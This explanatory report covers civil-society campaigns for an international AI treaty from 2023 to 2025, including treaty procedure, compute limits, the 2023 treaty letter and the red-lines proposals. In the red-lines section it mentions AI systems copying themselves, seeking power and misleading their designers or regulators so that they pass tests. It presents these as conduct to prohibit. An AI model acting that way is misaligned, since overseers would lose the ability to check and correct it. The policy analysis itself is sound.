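# Civil society campaigns for an international AI treaty, 2023–2025: their demands, their signers and their progress towards treaty text

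## Open letters, coalition platforms and treaties

From 2023 to 2025, scientists, advocacy groups and human-rights organisations published a series of documents asking governments for binding international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some were open letters, which people and organisations sign by name. Others were coalition platforms, sets of demands that several organisations adopt and campaign on together over time. The best known are an open letter of October 2023 in favour of an AI treaty and the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would forbid everywhere, whatever its benefits. The Global Call's organisers asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

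An open letter or coalition platform places no legal duties on the people and organisations that sign it, or on governments. The campaigns' achievements therefore depend on how much of what they asked for has since been written into law by states. States make law together by a fairly fixed procedure.

### How a treaty comes about

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. This definition follows Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. Conventions, charters, protocols and exchanges of notes can all be treaties, because a text's title carries little legal weight. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* also requires that the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, and it includes agreements made by international organisations with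 treaty-making power.

Talks among many states usually start from a negotiating mandate, a decision by states that authorises formal negotiations and fixes their scope. The Vienna Convention has no rules on this step. The mandate can be a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers of a few willing countries. Delegates then negotiate the wording. Each needs authority from their government, normally a document called "full powers", though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can act without one.

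Adoption fixes a treaty's text. It requires the consent of all the states that took part in the negotiations, except at an international conference, where a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting is enough. A conference can choose another rule by the same majority, and if it chooses consensus, any participating state can block adoption.

States then sign the treaty, which for most large treaties does not yet bind them. Signature confirms that the text is authentic and entitles a state to go on to ratification. It also obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. The time between signature and ratification allows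 a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of ratifications first, and some also require that certain kinds of state be among those ratifying. If the text sets no rule, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to it. From then on, each state that has consented is a "party", which must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

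States can limit or avoid a treaty's obligations in several ways. A state can join with a reservation, which exempts it from certain provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. It can withdraw under the treaty's terms. It can also decline to join, since under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them. This last option matters most for AI, because only a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems and chips.

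### Political agreements and company promises

A political agreement is a joint commitment by states that is not legally binding. The standard example in AI is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the end of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the United Nations guide, governments often choose the word "declaration" to avoid binding duties. But whether a text is binding depends on what the governments intended, not on its label. The British-Chinese Joint Declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty. Political agreements can also gain some binding force later, as parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did through customary law, the body of rules that states come to accept through practice.

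Voluntary company commitments are weaker still because they place no obligations on states. In July 2023, the Biden administration and seven leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safeguards, including security testing. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading companies pledged to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them later.

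*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, predicted that ratified conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress would initially depend on non-binding agreements and declarations of principle. Campaigners who want a treaty object more to the paper's pessimism than to its reasoning.

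### What a letter or platform can do

Under the Vienna Convention, only states make treaties, and an act on a state's behalf by someone without its authority has no legal effect unless the state confirms it. An open letter therefore cannot start negotiations, adopt a text or bind anyone, however eminent its signers. It can bring a subject to ministers' attention and give a government that already leans towards a treaty something to cite.

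Coalition platforms have a mostly practical advantage over open letters in treaty work. The wording of an open letter is fixed once it is published, and none of its signers has the authority to negotiate over it. A coalition has staff who can brief diplomats, propose treaty language and keep campaigning in the years between signature and ratification.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* were unusually clear about procedure. By the end of 2026, they wanted either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement in which willing states launch talks on a binding treaty. Either would be a negotiating mandate or a step towards one, which is the earliest stage of treaty-making. The call's main demand, an international agreement with robust enforcement by the same date, goes much further.

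The organisers cite as precedents the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which middle powers and civil society brought about although the largest military powers refused to join. These treaties show that campaigners can get a treaty, but it is less clear that the comparison helps with AI. The nuclear-armed states that stayed out of the 2017 treaty are not bound by it, and an AI treaty would likewise not bind the countries that host the leading developers if they stayed out.

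Campaigners can also write the treaty themselves. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published in November 2023, is a draft with definitions in Article 1 and a "Moratorium Threshold" in Article 2. It borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to its introduction, few concrete drafts existed at the time. A private draft has no more legal force than an open letter until a state takes it up, but it shows whether the demand can be written as rules.

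### Compute, frontier AI and superintelligence

Many of the demands depend on a few technical terms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that specialised chips run to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, reported in its June 2023 newsletter that Google had used about 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 with 24 zeros) to train its language model PaLM, roughly what a human brain performs in thirty years on the newsletter's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that serves as a limit or triggers duties. The think tank CFG, in its recommendations for the Seoul summit, wanted governments to treat models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times PaLM, as high-risk. A regulator can count compute before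 a model exists, when nobody can yet test what it is able to do, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### When a demand has become a clause

An operative clause is a treaty provision that creates a duty, a right or a procedure. The preamble, by contrast, records aims and motives. Campaign language often resembles a preamble, and five questions separate it from a clause:

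1. Whom does the provision bind?
2. What conduct does it cover?
3. Where does the threshold lie between what it permits and what it forbids?
4. How do the parties check compliance (verification)?
5. What follows a breach?

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, is a short example of treaty text that specifies who is bound, what is banned, where and from when. The United States and the Soviet Union each undertook "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT) at any place under its jurisdiction or control, from 31 March 1976.

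The provision bars two states from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The verbs "prohibit" and "prevent" also oblige each state to stop anyone else on its territory from doing so. This hardly mattered for nuclear tests but would matter a great deal for AI, because companies do most of the training. The two governments left explosions for peaceful purposes to a separate agreement. The threshold also needed detailed rules. A protocol that the two sides agreed in 1990 opens with 32 definitions, one of which counts several explosions as a single test, and adds up their yields, if they occur within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. Without such a rule, a government could split one large test into several small ones. Developers could evade a compute threshold in the same way by splitting up training runs.

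To verify compliance, the 1974 text relied on each side's own monitoring instruments ("national technical means"), a promise not to interfere with the other's, and a duty to consult. The 1990 protocol added shock-wave and seismic measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection from 35 kilotons. The Arms Control Center, a Washington research group, credits successful joint verification experiments with bringing about ratification, so in this case verification had to work before the limit could become binding.

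The treaty sets no penalty for a breach. A party could raise the matter in consultations, or withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Beyond that there is only the general law of treaties, codified in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to end or suspend it. If it has more, ending it takes the unanimous agreement of the other parties, but any of them may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of all. A treaty meant to restrain a race in AI development would probably fit that description. A breach by one state could then allow all the others to resume the race, which is a reason to include a better remedy in the text.

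The test ban settles four of the questions in its own text and leaves most of the fifth, about breach, to general law, so a clause can qualify without addressing breach. Failing to specify whom it binds or what it forbids is a much more serious defect.

A treaty's text can be complete long before the treaty takes effect. The wording of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was settled in July 1974, but the treaty entered into force only on 11 December 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States and the Soviet Union separately announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit pending ratification. For the next fourteen years, the limit rested on those political commitments. A campaigners' draft can likewise answer all five questions without binding any state, and a convention already in force can commit dozens of states to vague terms.

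### The campaign documents, 2023 to 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published one of the most famous AI statements of the period, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It does not call for a treaty or any other instrument, and it has no addressee or date for action. This was at least partly deliberate. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble gave the aim as to "open up discussion". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "global action" on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but he did not name a treaty either. The statement committed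 its signers to little, which may explain why company heads were willing to sign it.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully", according to the Center's newsletter. His government hosted the first AI safety summit five months later. However, the Center was reporting on its own success, and the timing alone does not establish how much the statement contributed to the summit.

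The other documents differ in whom they address and how close they come to treaty text. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked AI laboratories for a pause. *Urging an International AI Treaty* reproduces parts of the October 2023 open letter, whose signers asked governments for the "development and ratification" of a treaty. The letter's organisers issued a press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), on the eve of the UK summit. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from senior Chinese and Western scientists meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Policy researchers produced more detailed plans, first in *Taking control* (2023) and later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher (2025) presented the institute's treaty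 proposal in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

The Future of Life Institute lists two more open letters, one written jointly with The Elders, a group of former political leaders, and one on superintelligence. It dates the superintelligence letter 22 September 2025, although the public launch was in October. Meanwhile, rights organisations were lobbying over the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which states were already negotiating. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) is older than any of these documents.

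| Date | Document | Organiser or author | Demand in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Future of Life Institute | AI laboratories should halt training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety | None; it names a risk as a global priority |
| October 2023 | *Taking control* | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Global compute limits and a multinational AI research consortium |
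| 31 October 2023 | AI treaty open letter (*Urging an International AI Treaty*) | AI Treaty campaign | States should develop and ratify an international AI treaty |
| November 2023 | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Draft treaty text for a global moratorium above a compute threshold |
| 14 February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership | The Elders and the Future of Life Institute | World leaders should act on existential threats, including ungoverned AI |
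| 11 March 2024 | Consensus statement on red lines | IDAIS | Domestic rules and international collaboration should enforce red lines |
| 26 August 2025 | Treaty proposal to stop superintelligence | Scher, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international body should monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training |
| 22 September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | Governments should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 |
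| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

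## The 2023 open letter for an AI treaty

Tolga Bilge, a British master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen, led the small group that launched the AI treaty letter at aitreaty.org in late October 2023. He was also a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* lists his fellow organisers as Eli Lifland, co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety; Molly Hickman, a data scientist; Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect; and Siméon Campos, co-founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI. It does not describe any of them as a diplomat or an international lawyer.

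The letter grew out of a forecasting project described in *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, a page on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Samotsvety's forecasters had estimated the effects of the six-month training pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for in March 2023, and of a treaty to ban large training runs, dismantle large clusters of AI chips and promote cooperation on safety. Bilge asked for about $9,000 to improve the forecasts and the draft treaty. Austin Chen, who approved the project for the site, doubted that an open letter would achieve anything unless the group worked with others in the field. Bilge agreed and said he would not go ahead without significant support from AI safety and governance people. He had also noted that an early push might produce a weak treaty that made a strong one harder to get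 later.

The letter that followed is milder than the policy the forecasters had studied. Its four proposed elements do not include dismantling anything.

The organisers sent out their press release on 30 October, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. Besides the treaty itself, its one immediate request was for a working group at the summit "with broad international support" to develop a blueprint. This was the campaign's most practical demand, since such a group could have prepared a negotiating mandate. But the timing was poor. On the same day, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the G7 published principles for developers. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter from that week, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, covers the letter in one sentence, alongside several other campaigns. Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on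 the summit's first day, and diplomats usually draft such texts in advance, so the organisers would have needed to send the letter weeks earlier to change the agenda.

### The argument

The signers asked governments to respond to three kinds of "potentially catastrophic risks": misuse, in which people use AI to do harm; systemic risks, which come from the combined effect of many AI systems on society; and loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop a system. The treaty's central aim would be to prevent an "unchecked escalation" of AI capabilities while preserving AI's benefits.

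The letter does not explain why domestic laws would be insufficient. Bilge gave the reason in the press release, where he called the problem as much geopolitical as technical and wanted the United States and China to put their differences aside. A country that restrains its own companies has little to gain if a rival's companies carry on. The letter's four elements address this by restraining developers everywhere, through a compute limit and a compliance commission, and by giving states something in return, through a shared laboratory and access to safe models.

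### Compute thresholds that fall over time

The signers wanted international limits on how much compute developers could use to train any one model. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a limit on compute is a rough limit on capability.

The letter does not make clear whether developers would be forbidden to cross the compute threshold or would only take on extra duties if they did, a question a treaty would have to settle. The organisers' press release describes "limits on the amount of computation", which suggests a ban above the threshold. But Yoshua Bengio, the letter's most prominent signer, wrote in his accompanying statement that companies going beyond some level of compute should be "demonstrably safe", which would let a developer cross the threshold by proving safety.

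The letter also gives no figure for the limit. It does not specify what happens to models already trained above it, or whether later rounds of training count towards a model's total. It provides for lowering the limit over time to account for algorithmic improvements, but includes no procedure for doing so.

A fixed limit weakens as developers improve their model designs, data and training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. The team, from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute with the equation

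C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. As b rises, a developer needs less compute for the same C. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and its parties want to hold the permitted capability constant. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years must be 10²⁵/gᵗ FLOP. At 6x a year, it must fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two.

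If the parties leave the limit unchanged, capability keeps rising under it. On the paper's scale, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, while the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year in total. Progress under a fixed limit would then continue at more than half its recent pace. This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly under a limit as without one, which is doubtful because researchers use a lot of compute to find improvements.

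The estimate of 6x is very uncertain. To measure k, the researchers needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Across these families, the annual gain could be anything from 1x (no improvement) to 50x. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x, which the researchers are suspicious of but found no strong reason to exclude.

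The uncertainty compounds every year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Limit after one year (FLOP) | Limit after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (low end of the range) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 6x (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 9x (best algorithms) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 20x (Llama 3.1 only) | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| 50x (high end of the range) | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ |

After two years, the highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of 2,500. If the treaty cut the limit 6x a year and the true rate was 50x, developers would have about 70 times as much effective compute after two years as the parties had meant to allow. If the true rate was 1x, the parties would have cut the limit to a thirty-sixth of its original value for no reason, and companies would quickly point this out.

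The rate may also depend on the scale of training. Ho and colleagues suggest that efficiency might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they lacked the data to check. A rate that researchers measure at a treaty's starting limit may therefore no longer hold after the limit falls. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because producing such a model takes more compute than its own final training run uses. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether to count the larger model's compute too.

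The treaty could lower the limit on a fixed schedule or have an expert body revise it regularly. A fixed schedule is easy to check but, on this evidence, likely to be wrong. Regular revision could follow the evidence, but much of that evidence belongs to companies that keep their training methods secret. Revision also raises a legal difficulty, because a lower limit is a new obligation and states normally have to consent to new obligations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a way around this. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten controls on chemicals it already covers, and the change also binds states that voted against it. Governments accepted this for refrigerants and aerosols, but it is much less certain that the United States or China would accept it for AI, which both regard as a strategic industry.

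Each cut to the compute limit also makes verification harder. The Nvidia H100 chips that leading companies were buying in 2023 have a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in three months would take about 1,300 chips, and reaching 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP would take 36. Inspectors who began with a few very large data centres would soon have to monitor universities and medium-sized companies.

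Later drafters have kept the measure despite these problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still defined its training thresholds in FLOP in May 2026, according to the *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement.

### A "CERN for AI Safety"

The signers wanted a laboratory similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to pool money, expertise and knowledge for AI safety. CERN lets states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Without shared funding, each company and country has a reason to leave the spending to others, because safety research benefits everyone. Independent researchers also rarely have the computers they need to study the largest models.

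An AI laboratory could copy CERN's joint funding, shared equipment and international staff fairly easily, but not its openness. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Its member states could accept this because particle physics has few immediate commercial or military uses, whereas AI has many of both. Companies keep the models most worth studying as trade secrets, and research on how a model's safeguards fail can help people who want to remove them. An AI laboratory would also have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, while CERN never had to compete with private laboratories for staff.

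The laboratory's purpose is also unclear. The press release mentions only safety work, but the letter also describes a platform for "safe AI development". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, welcomed the idea as the "CERN for AI" he had wanted since 2017 and did not use the word "safety". If the laboratory is to build advanced models, the treaty has to state whether the compute limit applies to it. An exemption is hard to defend, because countries will ask why the laboratory may do training that is considered too dangerous for their own projects. The best argument for one is that an international laboratory could have tighter security and no commercial deadlines, which would make the same training run less risky. That may be true, but it would depend on the laboratory's ownership, location and control, which the letter does not specify.

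### Access to safe models

The signers proposed giving access to the APIs (application programming interfaces) of safe AI models, with capabilities kept within estimated safe limits, to reduce the incentive to race. An API lets outside users send requests to a model that stays on its operator's servers. A government that can use good models this way for its hospitals and schools has less reason to build its own.

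This bargain has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The letter's offer is reasonable for the many countries that have no leading AI developer, but it does little for the United States and China, which already have powerful models and compete partly for military advantage. The letter does not specify who would run the models, who would pay, or who would estimate the safe limits. Its most serious omission is a guarantee that the host state could not cut off access during a dispute. Without one, the promise is worth little to a country that gave up its own development. The organisers' press release leaves out the access proposal and lists only the letter's other three elements.

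### A compliance commission

The signers also wanted an international commission to monitor compliance, and the press release compared its role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States with safeguards agreements declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the declarations with visits, seals and cameras. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. An AI commission could work similarly, with states declaring large data centres and training runs and inspectors checking the declarations against records of chip sales and electricity use.

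The comparison is weaker on what inspectors would look for. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, which leave traces for years. A finished AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Advanced chips are closer to uranium because only a few companies can make them, but a chip does not ordinarily keep a record of the work it has done.

A bigger difficulty is who would face inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that have renounced nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI commission would have to start with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Both are permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any Council action against themselves. The IAEA's inspectors have never had to enforce a limit on the strongest powers,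 which would be the AI commission's purpose. The letter does not cover the commission's powers of inspection or the consequences of a breach.

Geoffrey Odlum, a former US diplomat who worked on nuclear non-proliferation and signed the letter, was more optimistic. He cited the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as proof that states can set "enforceable and verifiable" rules for dangerous technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is his strongest example because it has its own inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Nuclear arms control was also in poor shape when the letter appeared. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) described global arms control as being at a low ebb, with Russia having suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023 and the United States still not having ratified the ban on all nuclear tests.

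### What became of the campaign

The governments at Bletchley did not set up the working group. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a shared recognition of AI's opportunities and risks and of the need for collaborative action, but commits no state to a treaty. The outcome closest to the four elements was an international assessment of frontier AI, which Britain commissioned Bengio to produce and announced in the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). The assessment pooled research knowledge, as the signers had wanted, but created no laboratory. Ten countries and the European Union also endorsed cooperation with AI companies on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), but China was not among them. Britain, the United States and Singapore each founded a national body for the testing,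 according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

The organisers had no permanent coalition to keep pressing diplomats after the summit, and their efforts moved into other organisations. By 2025 Bilge was a policy researcher at ControlAI, a British campaign group, and his social media profile still listed the letter's website. Posts he shared that year show how the demands changed. In January ControlAI called for binding rules on dangerous AI development, which politicians from several British parties backed in February, and in September it began a campaign to prohibit superintelligence. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Bilge's co-organiser, Campos, among the first signers of the 2025 red lines call. The organisers' draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, still circulated among researchers, and *International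 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it alongside other treaty proposals.

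## Red lines and the 2025 Global Call

A red line restricts what people do with AI, or what an AI system does, however its developer trained it, whereas a compute limit, the main demand of the 2023 letter, restricts how developers train models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The words "under any circumstances" separate red lines from several looser limits that governments and campaigners often mention alongside them.

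A red line might prohibit any AI system from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which extra duties begin, so a developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards before continuing. A regulated use is lawful under conditions, so a state might let licensed laboratories use AI to study dangerous viruses. A moratorium stops a whole activity, such as training AI models on virus data, until a set date or until stated conditions are met.

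*AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, 2025), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, distinguishes limits on uses from limits on behaviours. Limits on uses restrict what people may do with AI, as the EU's AI Act does for video surveillance. Limits on behaviours restrict what the system itself may do, so in practice they bind its developer. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) must not spy on people through a webcam, even if that would help it with a legitimate request. Governments would mostly enforce limits on uses by punishing violators afterwards. For behaviours, they could also require safe design in advance, because a fine would not restore control of a system once people had lost it.

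Russell and his co-authors proposed three tests for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be a severe and obvious wrong, and the line should hold in every country and context. They also wanted compliance to require more than a simple filter on a model's output. Several of their nine examples failed these tests. Legal systems define defamation and discrimination differently. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. That line probably has the widest political support of the nine, so its lack of a clear definition is a bad sign for the others.

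### From Beijing to Seoul

Scientists had put red lines for AI on paper eighteen months before the Global Call. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The IDAIS signers agreed on five lines:

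- AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
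- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The other bans depend on the ban on deception, because inspectors cannot rely on a test that the system can fool. The ban concerning power covers what a system does, while those on copying, cyberattacks and deception cover what it is able to do. A developer would break a ban on an ability by building a system that has it, even if the system never used it.

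The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. A country's access to global markets would depend on its domestic rules passing an international audit. This last idea is unusual among the campaign documents because it gives states outside an agreement a commercial reason to comply.

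At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed how to stop developers and systems from breaching the Beijing red lines. They proposed emergency preparedness agreements between national AI safety authorities, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they also asked for "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. The fifth meeting produced a narrower declaration in London, which asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

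Governments and companies took up risk thresholds first. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 27 countries and the EU undertook to identify risk thresholds that frontier AI must not cross without effective mitigation, and 20 technology organisations made voluntary safety commitments, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion article to the Global Call. The companies' pledge to define intolerable risks included the words "unless adequately mitigated". This makes it a risk threshold, because a company that adequately mitigates the risk may proceed.

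Advocates soon blurred the distinction between red lines and thresholds. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, used the Seoul summit to urge agreement on international red lines, citing the Beijing statement, and described them as risks that may be "intolerable to the international community". The Global Call's organisers also describe company safety frameworks as red lines already in operation. They cite an OpenAI rule that the company would halt further development of models with critical cyber-offence abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. By the organisers' own definition this is a threshold, because the halt ends once the safeguards exist. Their complaint about Seoul was that nothing stopped a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none, but common thresholds would solve that problem without red lines.

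### The text and its competing wordings

Three organisations led the Global Call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signers at launch. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at the UN's high-level meeting marking its eightieth anniversary.

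The four-paragraph text begins with AI's potential benefits, then lists dangers: engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and systematic human-rights violations. The signers add that some advanced systems have already shown deceptive and harmful behaviour, and that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert in the coming years. They say that preventing "universally unacceptable risks" requires an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", which should build on existing frameworks and company commitments and hold all providers of advanced AI to "shared thresholds". They call on governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

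The call does not use the word "extinction". One of the organisers explained in the comments on their launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Policymakers also found loss of human control more concrete. Some team members had expected to finish the project within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it took until September.

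Campaigners and journalists have described the central demand in at least three ways, each setting a different standard for success. The call itself asks for an "international agreement", which could mean a treaty or a political agreement. The companion article asks for an "international political agreement", a phrase The Verge also quoted in its report, so the organisers were probably using it at launch. A joint declaration at a summit could satisfy that version. But the press release warns of escalating risks "without binding international rules", and the interviewer in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* understood the campaign to want binding safeguards by 2026, a demand that only a treaty would satisfy.

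A treaty could not put enforced red lines in place by the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026, even if the organisers' timetable held. Under that timetable, willing countries would raise red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI would define verifiable ones. States would endorse a first set at the India summit in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would put a fuller set into an outcome document in Geneva in July. Treaty negotiations would only be opening at the end of the year. A political agreement that states applied through their own laws could perhaps meet the deadline.

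The organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. National governments would license advanced AI systems, order safety audits and impose severe penalties on violators. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance across countries. The plans cover violations by companies but include little on violations by governments.

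Some of the organisers' guests doubted the treaty route. On 4 December 2025, ten weeks after the launch, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable, held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports broad agreement that governments would make more progress through procurement rules, financing conditions, sector regulation and model laws than by waiting for an ambitious treaty. The participants expected governments to avoid binding limits while competing over AI. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) had called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines.

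### Examples without a fixed list

The Global Call contains no list of red lines. Its website gives examples, with a note that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. This allows someone who wants to ban bioweapons assistance to sign without agreeing about voice cloning, and it leaves some decisions to the negotiating states. However, two signers may have endorsed quite different bans.

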